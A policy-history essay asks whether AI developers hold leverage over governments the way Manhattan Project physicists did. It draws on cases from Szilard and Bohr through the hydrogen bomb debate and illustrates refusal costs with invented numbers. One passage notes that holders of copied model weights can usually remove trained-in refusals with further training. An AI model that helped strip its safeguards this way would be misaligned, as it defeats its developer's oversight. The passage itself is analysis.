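# How Private AI Developers Differ from the Manhattan Project Scientists, and What That Means for Their Leverage

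## What does the comparison with the Manhattan Project claim about AI builders?

The Manhattan Project was the Anglo-American programme that produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It began in late 1942, when the US Army Corps of Engineers took over most of a smaller civilian research effort. The Army kept control of the technology until January 1947, when a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over production. Brigadier General Leslie Groves ran the project. Under him, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bombs. The laboratory tested its first device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. In August, American aircraft dropped one bomb on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki.

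Physicists were a small part of the Manhattan Project, though they have come to represent it. The historian Alex Wellerstein puts the direct staff at more than 125,000 at the peak, and because turnover was high, some 500,000 Americans worked on the project in total. Los Alamos ended the war with a little over 2,500 people, about 2 percent of the peak workforce, and had about as many chemists, metallurgists and engineers, each, as physicists. Other scientists worked at more than two dozen universities. The project cost about $2 billion during the war. Roughly 80 percent of both the labour and the money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, where industrial companies ran the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium.

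Comparisons between the Manhattan Project and artificial intelligence are now routine. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds them throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and the press. She cites the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She also notes "no shortage" of comparisons between AI developers and Oppenheimer. Scholars also draw on nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that look to it for lessons about governing AI.

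Much of that writing is about the technology, including how dangerous it is, whether rival states will race for it, and what sort of treaty might hold. A narrower comparison is about the builders, meaning the people or firms that create a powerful technology. The builders compared here are the bomb scientists and the frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the best capability of the day.

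### The argument from precedent

People who defend building frontier AI in order to influence it often begin from inevitability. The online commenter kouteiheika quotes a passage, apparently from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which describes the firm's work as "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the reasoning goes, developers who care about safety had better be at the frontier. That is a bet about which company builds the technology, and governments do not appear in it. The physicists fill the gap, because they built a terrifying weapon and then advised the state on what to do with it. Step by step, the argument is:

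1. The physicists built the bomb.
2. Building it gave them access to officials and authority on nuclear questions.
3. AI developers stand in the same position.
4. So building frontier AI buys influence over how governments control it.

Writers rarely state the whole argument. They tend to assert one premise and let the reader supply the rest. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an opinion piece from this month, concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have "considerable influence and agency", and with it a heavy moral and political responsibility. This applies the argument's second premise to the present. Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges*, an essay prompted by the 2023 film *Oppenheimer*, likewise says that scientists of the period "held substantial political sway", though it says they lost their place in security decisions after the government's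 hearing against Oppenheimer.

Others accept that the two groups are alike but draw the opposite conclusion. *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (Posner, 2026) argues that today's AI engineers are raising alarms just as the bomb scientists did, and that the bomb scientists "felt impotent", with no power to limit what they were making. A second opinion piece at Common Dreams stresses that wartime secrecy suppressed the atomic scientists' dissent. So people who agree on the third premise disagree about the second. Both sides can cite real cases. According to Wellerstein, the scientists with influence pushed for things that military and political leaders already found acceptable, and the authorities deliberately blocked the few who pushed the other way.

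The second premise also has a problem of cause and effect, because some of the access came before anyone had built anything. Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, which the physicist Leo Szilard drafted, led to a government Uranium Committee in 1939, three years before the Manhattan Project existed. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran wartime research, took the case for a bomb directly to Roosevelt, who approved it apparently without consulting anyone else. That access came from scientific fame and the war. If they explain most of the access, then building the weapon produced less of it than the argument requires.

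Even the first premise is somewhat too strong. The physicists designed the bomb and worked out how to make its fuel, but producing the fuel took an industrial effort that Wellerstein treats as indispensable. He also finds it plausible that the project's least replaceable person was Groves, an Army engineer. A builder who supplies one necessary part of a technology can still have great influence, since refusing to supply it stops the whole project. But the suppliers of the other necessary parts can have the same influence, and the state may find some suppliers much easier to replace than others.

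On the third premise, *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) compares the reasons the bomb's makers gave for carrying on, as recorded in Richard Rhodes's history, with what AI developers say now, and finds them "eerily similar". Two of these reasons are that discovery is inevitable and that the enemy will get there first. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, thought the likely civilian deaths might make the bomb unsuitable for British use, but argued that Germany might be building one anyway. The similarity in motives is striking, but it doesn't show that the two groups have the same power to stop the work, because two people can give the same reason for staying in a job even if only one of them could halt the enterprise by leaving.

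The objections to the comparison are stronger on the builders' position than on their motives. Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) observe in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* that the US government paid for the bomb, whereas private industry pays for AI and employs most of the talent. Zhang (2025) writes in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* that the state seized the land, set the agenda and controlled the patents in the 1940s, whereas Washington is now "standing in line like any other customer". (Zhang also says the state hired the scientists, but universities and companies under government contract employed most of them.) The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, locates the difference in "political economy". He contrasts "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls" with an industry that runs on junk bonds and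 the greed of trillionaires, and repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

These objections show that the positions differ, but not who gains from the difference. Zhang describes a state that has lost control to its suppliers, which would make AI companies stronger than the physicists ever were. One could as easily argue that a company with investors and lenders to satisfy has more to lose from a quarrel with the state than a professor on wartime leave. The comparison can still be useful where the precedent doesn't transfer. Hatz argues of nuclear policy in general that finding out why a successful measure would not work for AI is a useful lesson in itself.

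### Leverage, advice and fame

The argument's conclusion also relies on a vague word, "influence." It can mean that officials ask for a builder's opinion, that the public reveres the builder, or that the builder gets the government to do something it otherwise wouldn't have done. Only the last would justify building a dangerous technology in order to steer it.

Leverage here means the ability to change a government's decision because the government needs something the builder can withhold. A builder that has already handed over its work has nothing left to withhold, however much the government needs that work. A builder that is free to walk away also lacks leverage if the government can quickly get the same work elsewhere.

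Being consulted does not show that a builder has leverage. In 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the US Secretary of War on the bomb, asked a panel of four physicists, including Oppenheimer, whether the United States should first demonstrate the weapon to Japan without killing anyone. The panel opposed the idea, and the planned attacks went ahead. We can't tell from that exchange whether the opposite answer would have changed anything. When advice agrees with what officials already intend, an observer can't tell whether it influenced them, so leverage can be observed only when the builder and the state want different things.

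Experts can also profit from advising a government without changing what it does. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, describes the historian Benjamin Wilson's new book on Cold War experts. According to Wilson, these experts gained power and money by advising the government while campaigning publicly for arms control and working privately for weapons makers. They had excellent access, but that does not show their advice restrained anyone, and their income gave them a reason not to press it too hard.

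Public admiration gives even less leverage. Oppenheimer was about as celebrated as a scientist can be when he met President Truman after the war and told him that he felt he had blood on his hands. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) recounts that Truman later called him a crybaby in a letter. Oppenheimer's fame had got him the meeting, but it gave him little leverage because the government already had the bomb.

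The comparison is also ambiguous about who the builder is. Gibbons points to the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, who individually decide whether to release a model that others might use to do large-scale harm. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary written by a venture capitalist early in the second Trump administration, focuses on the staff. It cites an AI technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number had since grown, and argues that researchers have real power because they are scarce and their employers cannot quickly replace them.

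That is a good argument about leverage over the employer. When researchers threaten to quit, the company has to listen. The threat affects the government only if the company would then fail to deliver something the government needs, or if the company adopts the researchers' demand. The commentary also concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release and that others will replace those who resign. Employees' leverage over a company is best assessed separately from the company's leverage over a state, since one can be strong while the other is weak.

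### Measuring what a refusal costs

A builder's leverage depends on what the government loses if the builder refuses. That loss depends on the value of the builder's work, the value of what the next-best supplier could provide, and the replacement time, which is how long the government would need to get equal work from someone else.

State's loss = (value of the builder's work − value of the next-best supplier's work) × replacement time

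Suppose, with invented numbers, that a builder's work is worth 10 units a month to the government, no one else can supply anything useful, and developing a substitute would take 48 months. If the builder refuses, the government loses (10 − 0) × 48 = 480 units. Now suppose a rival already offers work worth 8 units a month and could match the builder in 6 months. The builder's work is as good as before, but if it refuses, the government loses only (10 − 8) × 6 = 12 units, one-fortieth as much.

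A party's outside option is what it can fall back on if it walks away from a deal. For the state, that is the next-best supplier. The builder's might be other customers or a university post, and the better it is, the less the builder loses by refusing. Suppose the builder would lose 30 units by refusing, through lost income and retaliation. In the first case, the state would lose sixteen times as much as the builder, so it has a strong reason to negotiate. In the second, the builder would lose two and a half times as much as the state, so officials can wait.

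The same arithmetic applies to durability, which is how long leverage lasts after the technology works and others can supply it. The table follows one invented builder through three stages of a technology's life, with the loss from refusing fixed at 30.

| Stage (invented numbers) | Builder's work, per month | Next-best work, per month | Replacement time, months | State's loss from refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
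| No rival | 10 | 0 | 48 | 480 |
| Rival half as good | 10 | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Rival close behind | 10 | 8 | 6 | 12 |

Between the second stage and the third, the state's loss drops below the builder's. If that happens two years after the technology first works, this builder's leverage lasts about two years, even if its work remains brilliant.

This measure is crude. It treats the gap between suppliers as fixed until the replacement is ready. If a rival improved steadily from 0 to 10 over the 48 months, the loss in the first case would fall by half, to 240. The measure also counts every month equally, but some months matter more than others in a war, and even a short replacement time can do serious harm to a government with a deadline. Wellerstein notes that the project only just produced three bombs by the summer of 1945, and that a few more months' delay could easily have meant no bomb before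 an invasion of Japan or the end of the war.

Leverage also depends on the size of the demand. A state facing a loss of 480 units if it refuses will still refuse a concession that would set it back 500, and one facing a loss of 12 may grant a trivial request to avoid the trouble. Losses also affect the two sides differently, since losing 30 units might bankrupt a company, while a superpower can absorb a loss of 480.

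The most serious complication is that a state can use force to change how much leverage a company has. Torenberg, who works at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, imagines Truman in mid-1945 facing a private bomb company led by Oppenheimer. The company has two bombs ready but will not allow their use on Japanese cities. It offers a demonstration over uninhabited territory, or a bomb with a switch that disarms it over population centres. On the measure above, the company has enormous leverage because the bombs are hugely valuable and no one else can supply them. Torenberg admits that the right response is not obvious, but he doubts that anyone should tolerate a firm extracting concessions this way.

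The technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* in March 2026, when the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for keeping two limits on military use of its models. He argues that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. He concludes that, to the extent that AI is that powerful, its builders can either accept a subordinate position or expect the state to destroy them. He grants that the models of the time did not yet rival the military.

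If Thompson is right, there is a limit to a builder's leverage. A builder that becomes indispensable gives the state a reason to seize the work, which cuts the replacement time, or to threaten the firm with ruin, which makes refusing far more damaging. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long called for government oversight of AI, replies that Thompson moves from predicting how powerful states behave to telling people to accept it. He also doubts that fear of a private nuclear power explains the Anthropic case, since a government with that fear would have acted against the whole industry rather than singling out one company over contract terms. This second objection matters more here. It does not refute Thompson's general logic, with which Wiblin says he partly agrees, but it makes one contract dispute weak evidence for whether the limit exists or where it lies.

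We can judge each difference between the physicists and the AI developers by which of these quantities it changes, and for how long. Other customers reduce what the builder loses by refusing. Competing developers raise the value of the state's next-best supplier, and scarce skills lengthen the replacement time. Secrecy might slow rivals down or silence the builder, and public trust affects how much a government can punish the builder before voters object. These effects may not last equally long. A rival company's new model could close most of the gap between the builder and the next-best supplier in an afternoon. A law letting the state seize a model's weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run it, would shorten the replacement time for as long as the law stayed in force.

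## How much influence did the physicists have, and how long did it last?

The clearest case of a physicist using leverage over the US government came in 1940, over a research grant. According to Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), the government's Uranium Committee had authorised $6,000 for experiments on fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, but then took months to pay. That spring, with money still outstanding, Szilard drafted a letter for Einstein to send to the White House, warning that without the funds Szilard would publish a paper on how a chain reaction in uranium could work. He and the physicist Enrico Fermi soon had their money, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*. We can't be sure that the threat was the reason, since the committee was slow with everything. But Szilard could bargain with his silence because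 officials had not yet imposed secrecy on the field.

The conditions changed in October 1941, when Roosevelt approved a much larger effort. He reserved decisions about any resulting weapon for himself, advised by a Top Policy Group of the vice president, the secretary of war, the Army's chief of staff, Vannevar Bush, and Bush's deputy James Conant, a chemist and president of Harvard. Bush then told the atomic scientists to stay out of policy, as Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Ord considers this a large mistake, because much of the best thinking about the weapon came from the scientists, while the politicians spent very little time on it.

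From then on, officials wanted the physicists' views on technical questions, such as which designs to pursue and how much plutonium to make, but not on whether to build a weapon, or whether and how to use it. How much influence the physicists seem to have had depends heavily on which kind of question we count.

### Bohr's meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt, 1944

Niels Bohr, the Danish founder of the quantum theory of the atom, was the most famous physicist after Einstein. He escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943 and joined the British scientists on the project. He wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it. He thought the Soviet Union would lose all trust in its allies if it learned of the weapon only from its use, whereas an early approach might lead to international control and prevent an arms race.

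Bohr worked through well-placed friends, as Aaserud traces in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*. Sir John Anderson, the minister who oversaw the British side of the project, and Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, were sympathetic but would not back him officially. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, took the idea to Roosevelt and brought back encouragement. Bohr's meeting with Churchill on 16 May 1944, three weeks before D-Day, went badly. Churchill spent much of it talking to his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, whom he asked, according to Physics World, whether Bohr was talking about "politics or physics".

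Roosevelt was much warmer on 26 August and promised to raise Bohr's ideas with Churchill. Three weeks later the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialled a short secret agreement, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code word for the project. They refused to inform the world about the bomb and ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Churchill wrote to Cherwell that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least shown how near he was to "mortal crimes".

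According to Ord, Bohr convinced Roosevelt, and Churchill then blocked the plan. I would put less weight on Roosevelt's conversion, because he initialed the refusal. Three days after Hyde Park, he also told Bush about Frankfurter's visit, and Bush gathered that the president had "professed ignorance" of what Frankfurter was talking about (Bush, 1944, *Bush's Memo of Conference*). That is hard to reconcile with Frankfurter's report that Roosevelt was impressed. Roosevelt may simply have been agreeable to everyone in turn.

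The leaders also seem to have rejected something Bohr had not proposed. In lectures later printed in The New York Review of Books, Oppenheimer explained that Bohr wanted a private approach to Stalin first, with a public announcement only if the two sides reached an understanding. Bohr was world-famous and met both heads of government within four months, but as far as we can tell, neither considered his actual proposal.

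Bush's position was not much better. He belonged to the Top Policy Group, yet Roosevelt had settled postwar atomic relations with Britain without him. In the *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush wrote that he was "much disturbed" to find that the president had negotiated without the American group's advice. According to the notes on *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, American officials had no authenticated copy of the agreement after Roosevelt died, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask London for a photograph of it.

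Bohr had access to political leaders but no leverage over them. Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr's real function at Los Alamos was to make the enterprise seem hopeful. Bohr's departure would have hurt morale but probably would not have delayed the bomb by much.

### The Chicago scientists and the Scientific Panel, 1945

In 1945 scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago took up Bohr's cause (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Their laboratory had designed the reactors that made plutonium, and most of that work was finished, so they had time to think about what came next but very little work left that they could withhold.

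Szilard, who worked there, tried to reach the president directly in May. He secured a White House appointment, but the president's staff sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan and proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking" had made an unfavourable impression on him.

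A committee of seven Chicago scientists, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, then wrote a report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), dated 11 June, proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves. It appealed to American interests as well as to conscience. It argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control, and that if such control was impossible, an early attack would start the arms race sooner and waste part of America's lead. It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome that lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

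The paper came too late, because the Interim Committee had already concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, forwarded the paper with a critical covering note, and Stimson may never have seen it. The paper had said that the decision should not be left "to military tacticians alone", but a military censor softened this phrase to one about considerations of military tactics.

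Compton also sat on the four-man panel that, on 16 June, rejected a demonstration. In its *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), the panel disclaimed any "special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised. It thereby accepted the separation between technical advice and policy that Bush had set in 1941. Franck and colleagues had also said they did not presume to speak with authority on policy, but they thought their knowledge gave them a duty to speak anyway.

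Yet the panel's report also gave advice that the government had not been planning to follow. It recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, and inviting suggestions on how to cooperate. The Interim Committee agreed that Truman should talk to the allies at the Potsdam conference in July. There he remarked to Stalin, casually and without his own interpreter, that the United States had a powerful new weapon, and according to Oppenheimer he said little more about it.

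Truman's government followed the panel's advice where it agreed with the government's plans, and treated its unwelcome recommendation as no more than a remark. If the panel had favoured a demonstration, the government would probably have listened respectfully and made the same decision, though one comparison can't settle the question.

Szilard made a last appeal on 17 July, the day after the first successful test. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had detailed surrender terms and a chance to accept them. The petition went from Compton to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who held it until August. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, neither Stimson nor Truman ever received it.

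### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

After the war, some physicists gained a formal channel to the government. The AEC's General Advisory Committee (GAC), a group of outside scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, advised the commissioners directly. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the commissioners asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. It would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite a fusion reaction in heavy hydrogen. Designers could make the explosion larger by adding more of this cheap fuel, limited only by the weight an aircraft or ship could deliver.

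None of the eight members present endorsed the project, even though their report of 30 October gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the United States should never produce it, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing" and proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. Both groups argued that the existing atomic stockpile was enough for retaliation if the Soviet Union built one.

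The commissioners told Truman in a memorandum that they could not settle the question themselves, and they attached the committee's advice (*Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

The first part of the same report, which people rarely mention, called for studies of how to make more plutonium and enriched uranium, more work on tactical atomic weapons for the battlefield, and a prompt start on reactors to produce neutrons. It also supported "boosters", which use a little fusion to make an ordinary atomic bomb more efficient. The government did all of these things over the next few years, so it took the report's advice on means, but it overruled the advice on whether to build the hydrogen bomb. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the history offers, since the same people gave both kinds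 of advice through the same channel on the same weekend.

Even the half of the committee's advice that the government accepted is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because the armed forces wanted more bombs anyway. The committee also could not control how the government used its technical advice. The majority had specified that the new reactors were not a step towards the Super, but the government built reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina that made tritium, a form of hydrogen, for hydrogen bombs.

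To build the hydrogen bomb, the government needed people who could do the physics, not the GAC's approval, and Edward Teller, among others, was eager to do the work. The United States tested its first large fusion device in November 1952 and founded a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, the same year. In 1954 the AEC took away Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing on charges that included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York later judged the committee's advice basically correct.

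### The President's Science Advisory Committee, 1957–1973

Physicists had their best access to a president after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The next month Eisenhower brought an existing group of science advisers into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. James Killian, the president of MIT, was its first chairman and saw Eisenhower regularly.

Many of the committee's members wanted to stop nuclear testing. In April 1958 the committee advised Eisenhower that a halt would be to America's advantage. Teller and the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had been telling him the opposite. Eisenhower proposed technical talks with the Soviet Union that month, and the United States suspended its tests in the autumn. The suspension broke down in 1961, but in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except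 those underground.

I think this is the strongest case of physicists influencing *whether* a government did something with nuclear weapons, though their influence is hard to isolate. Radioactive fallout had made testing unpopular, and Eisenhower was already looking for an arms agreement he could defend. He lacked technical advice independent of the AEC, and the committee could supply it. Its members never had to threaten to withhold anything, because the president wanted their advice.

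The President's Science Advisory Committee worked less well once presidents stopped wanting it. Under Nixon, several current and former members publicly opposed an antimissile system that he supported. The physicist Richard Garwin, a member of the committee, testified to Congress against a government-backed supersonic airliner, and Congress stopped funding it in 1971. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973. He lost little by doing so, since he could get technical advice from his own departments.

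*Physicists in Politics* (Gottfried 1999) gives physicists more credit than this account of private advice does, arguing that their public opposition to the arms race gave them a pivotal role in setting the political agenda. This was influence over voters and legislators, which scientists also used in the 1945–46 campaign over the atomic energy bill. It depends neither on a president's goodwill nor on the state needing the physicists' work.

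### Does only the decision-maker count?

*The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis for the consultancy Bismarck Analysis, concludes from the wartime failures that to influence decisions dependably, you "must yourself be the decision-maker". Bohr and Szilard had prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to powerful people, but those people ignored them. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, a review of the report, is not fully convinced by this conclusion but accepts a weaker claim, that anyone who wants influence needs a good understanding of the institutions involved.

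Bush is the obvious test of the strong thesis. He wasn't the decision-maker, yet in 1940 he got Roosevelt to approve a new wartime research agency in a meeting that lasted under ten minutes. Palladium's article attributes his success to organisation, political skill and an understanding of Washington, whereas Szilard had "no leverage, and little political skill". It notes that Bush generally left policy to generals and statesmen. So the thesis looks false for technical means, but it is more plausible on use. By 1945 Bush, Conant and the physicist Karl Compton all favoured international control, according to Oppenheimer. All three sat on the Interim Committee, but this did not secure the early approach to Moscow that Bohr had wanted.

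One reply to Burja and Lerangis is that the scientists' goals were unusually hard to achieve, which I find convincing for international control. In 1946 a group that included Oppenheimer drafted a plan to put dangerous atomic activities under an international authority. The US government adopted much of it, and Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations, but the Soviet Union refused. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe have studied the Baruch Plan as a precedent for controlling other powerful technologies, and their work suggests that the political climate gave it very little chance from the start. The physicists had considerable influence on the American proposal but still didn't get international control, and Szilard would have met the same Soviet refusal even if he had been better connected.

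This reply doesn't apply to decisions that Washington could make alone. Truman did not need Stalin's agreement to stage a demonstration of the atomic bomb in 1945 or to hold off on the hydrogen bomb in 1950, and the physicists who opposed him lost both times.

Another reply is that experts have done better in other fields. At the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, biologists agreed on limits for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Chemists' warnings about the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and Britain enacted a limit on embryo research that the Warnock committee had recommended. Asilomar fits the thesis, since the biologists were restricting experiments that they controlled. One of the physicists' own successes also fits, because it came in 1940, when they could still decide what to publish. Szilard persuaded Fermi to hold back a result on graphite,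 and Ord thinks this probably pushed the German programme towards a worse reactor material.

The ozone and embryo cases count against the strong thesis, but in both, governments had asked for expert guidance or could follow it without giving up too much. Together with Eisenhower and the test ban, they support a narrower claim than Burja and Lerangis make, that experts can sway a government that is undecided or wants a reason to do what they recommend, but rarely stop one that has made up its mind.

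### What ended the physicists' leverage

The physicists probably had the most leverage between the opening of Los Alamos in spring 1943 and the first test in July 1945. The government badly needed their work and had a deadline. If a large part of the laboratory had refused to continue, Groves could not have replaced them in a few months. No large group refused. Most of the physicists feared a German bomb until Germany's defeat in May 1945, and by then they were weeks from finishing.

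The physicists' leverage lasted a little over two years, and nobody used it to change policy. The successful test ended most of it, because the government then had a working design and factories producing the fuel. The government needed new physics for the hydrogen bomb, but by then it could choose among physicists, and enough of them were willing to work on it. The physicists kept an advisory role until 1973, but a president could end it at any time.

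## Were the bomb scientists government employees, and who kept what they built?

Seidel notes in *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense* (1992) that the vast majority of American scientists worked in industry or at universities when the war began. The government mobilised many of them by paying their employers. At Los Alamos the employer was the University of California, under contract W-7405-ENG-36, which it concluded with the Army on 15 April 1943. Zhang makes a common mistake in saying that the state hired the bomb scientists.

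### How a university came to employ the staff of Los Alamos

Groves had wanted the Army to run the laboratory, with the scientists as commissioned officers. But I. I. Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists Oppenheimer was trying to recruit, balked at joining a military laboratory, where rank could settle a scientific argument. By January 1943, when officials first outlined a contract with the university, Groves and Oppenheimer had already chosen the site, the equipment and many of the people. Seidel describes the contract as a compromise between Groves and the people who would work only for a civilian project.

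Conant and Groves set out the terms in a letter to Oppenheimer dated 25 February 1943. The laboratory would at first be "on a strictly civilian basis", with the university handling staff and purchasing for the War Department. In a second period, starting no earlier than 1 January 1944, the scientists and engineers would become officers, because the work would by then be dangerous and need tighter security. Bacher joined but submitted a resignation that would take effect if the Army took over. Rabi came only as a consultant. Groves never put the second period into effect, and the laboratory stayed civilian to the end of the war.

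Groves gave way because most of the best physicists were already busy with radar and other war projects, and as civilians they could choose their jobs. The University of Illinois kept one of them, Donald Kerst, until August 1943, although Los Alamos badly wanted the accelerator he was perfecting. A Princeton group under Robert Wilson had much less to bargain with than Bacher did, because the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence had cancelled its project in favour of his own. That left it "a research team without a problem", and its members signed up together.

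The scientists had leverage in early 1943 and used it. Groves changed a decision because he needed their labor, which they could withhold. But he gave up little, since he kept control of the site, the security rules and the purpose of the work. He conceded only on who would employ the scientists and whether they would wear uniforms, and in his letter he described even that as temporary.

The University of California had even less control than the scientists did. Robert Underhill, secretary of the Regents, the university's governing board, negotiated the contract without knowing what the laboratory was for, and the Regents did not know either. Officials told him the laboratory would never have more than 250 people, but it had about ten times that many by the end of the war. *History's Coils* (Pelfrey, 2018) reports that the university's president, Robert Sproul, once speculated that the project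 might be devising "a death ray". For security reasons, the university had nobody on the site with authority comparable to Oppenheimer's or the military commander's. It supplied purchasing and personnel services and relied on the few professors who had joined the project to judge whether the work was proper.

The university also had little commercial interest in the work. The government's overhead payments on the university's wartime research contracts exceeded the expected costs by $2.5 million. The university could charge half of that to its pension system, and it returned the rest.

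This arrangement outlasted the war, though the university at first tried to give up the contract. The government appointed the laboratory's first postwar director without consulting the university. In 1970 a faculty committee called the university a "benevolent absentee landlord" whose management was "nominal". Pelfrey identifies one practical benefit for the staff, who could not be fired by the Department of Energy, a successor to the AEC. After a security scandal in 1999, the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, demanded in front of television cameras that the laboratory's director dismiss several people, and the director refused. The government could still withdraw a scientist's security clearance, which would end his secret work whoever employed him.

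Contractors also ran other parts of the project. The University of Chicago managed the Metallurgical Laboratory. The chemical company Monsanto prepared polonium in Dayton, Ohio, for the device that started the bomb's chain reaction, and DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. These contractors hired and paid their own people, but they did not keep what they made.

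### Delivering a bomb and selling access to a model

Ownership separates the physicists from AI developers much more clearly than employment does. The government owned the Los Alamos site, the uranium and plutonium, and the finished bombs, and Zhang observes that it also controlled the patents. A Los Alamos team still had to assemble the bombs on Tinian, the Pacific island from which the bombers flew. After that, the military could use them without any physicist's agreement. A physicist could refuse to work on the next weapon, but he couldn't take back the ones he had helped make or choose their targets.

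A company that sells access to an AI model gives up much less. Customers send requests over a network to a model running on computers that the company owns or rents, so the weights stay with the company. It can therefore close an account, change the terms of use or withdraw a model long after a customer has come to depend on it. It can also enforce some of its limits by training the model to refuse certain requests.

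How much a government loses when a builder refuses to serve it depends on whether it has bought access or a copy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the builder's service would be worth 10 units a month to the government over the coming year, including improvements. The best rival's service is worth 5 and would take 12 months to catch up. If the government only rents access, it loses (10 − 5) × 12 = 60 units when the builder cuts it off.

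If the customer holds its own copy of the current weights, it can fall back on that copy. In a slow-moving field the copy might still be worth 9 units a month, so the loss over 12 months is only (10 − 9) × 12 = 12. In a fast-moving field the copy might be worth 6, and the loss is (10 − 6) × 12 = 48, not far short of what the renter would lose. A bomb built in 1945 was still a formidable weapon in 1950, whereas an AI model falls behind within a year. An AI developer can therefore keep some leverage even over a customer that has the weights, as long as the developer improves its models faster than its rivals do.

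Selling access also makes the developer dependent on the customer, because it loses income for as long as it refuses service. Some developers also supply the model itself. If a government runs a model on its own isolated computers, as it may want to for classified work, the developer can't switch the model off and may not know how officials are using it. Releasing an open-weight model, which anyone can download, is even closer to handing over a bomb, since the developer can never recall it. Either kind of copy keeps the refusals that the developer trained into it, but whoever holds the copy can usually remove them with more training. A state that dislikes depending on a supplier can therefore insist on a copy or take one by law.

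### Who can say no inside an AI company

If a company's leverage comes from being able to stop or change a service, that leverage belongs to the people who can order the company to do so. At OpenAI, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the commercial company, and owns 26 percent of it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Microsoft owns slightly more, 27 percent, but does not appoint the board (Pritchard, 2026, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*). The Foundation would keep control even if it sold its whole stake, because it also holds a special share (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*).

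The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Normally, though, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal group. The committee's independence is hard to judge from outside. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, while many of the Foundation's directors sit on both. The committee's power covers safety procedures and releases, so executives would normally decide whether to sell access to a defence ministry.

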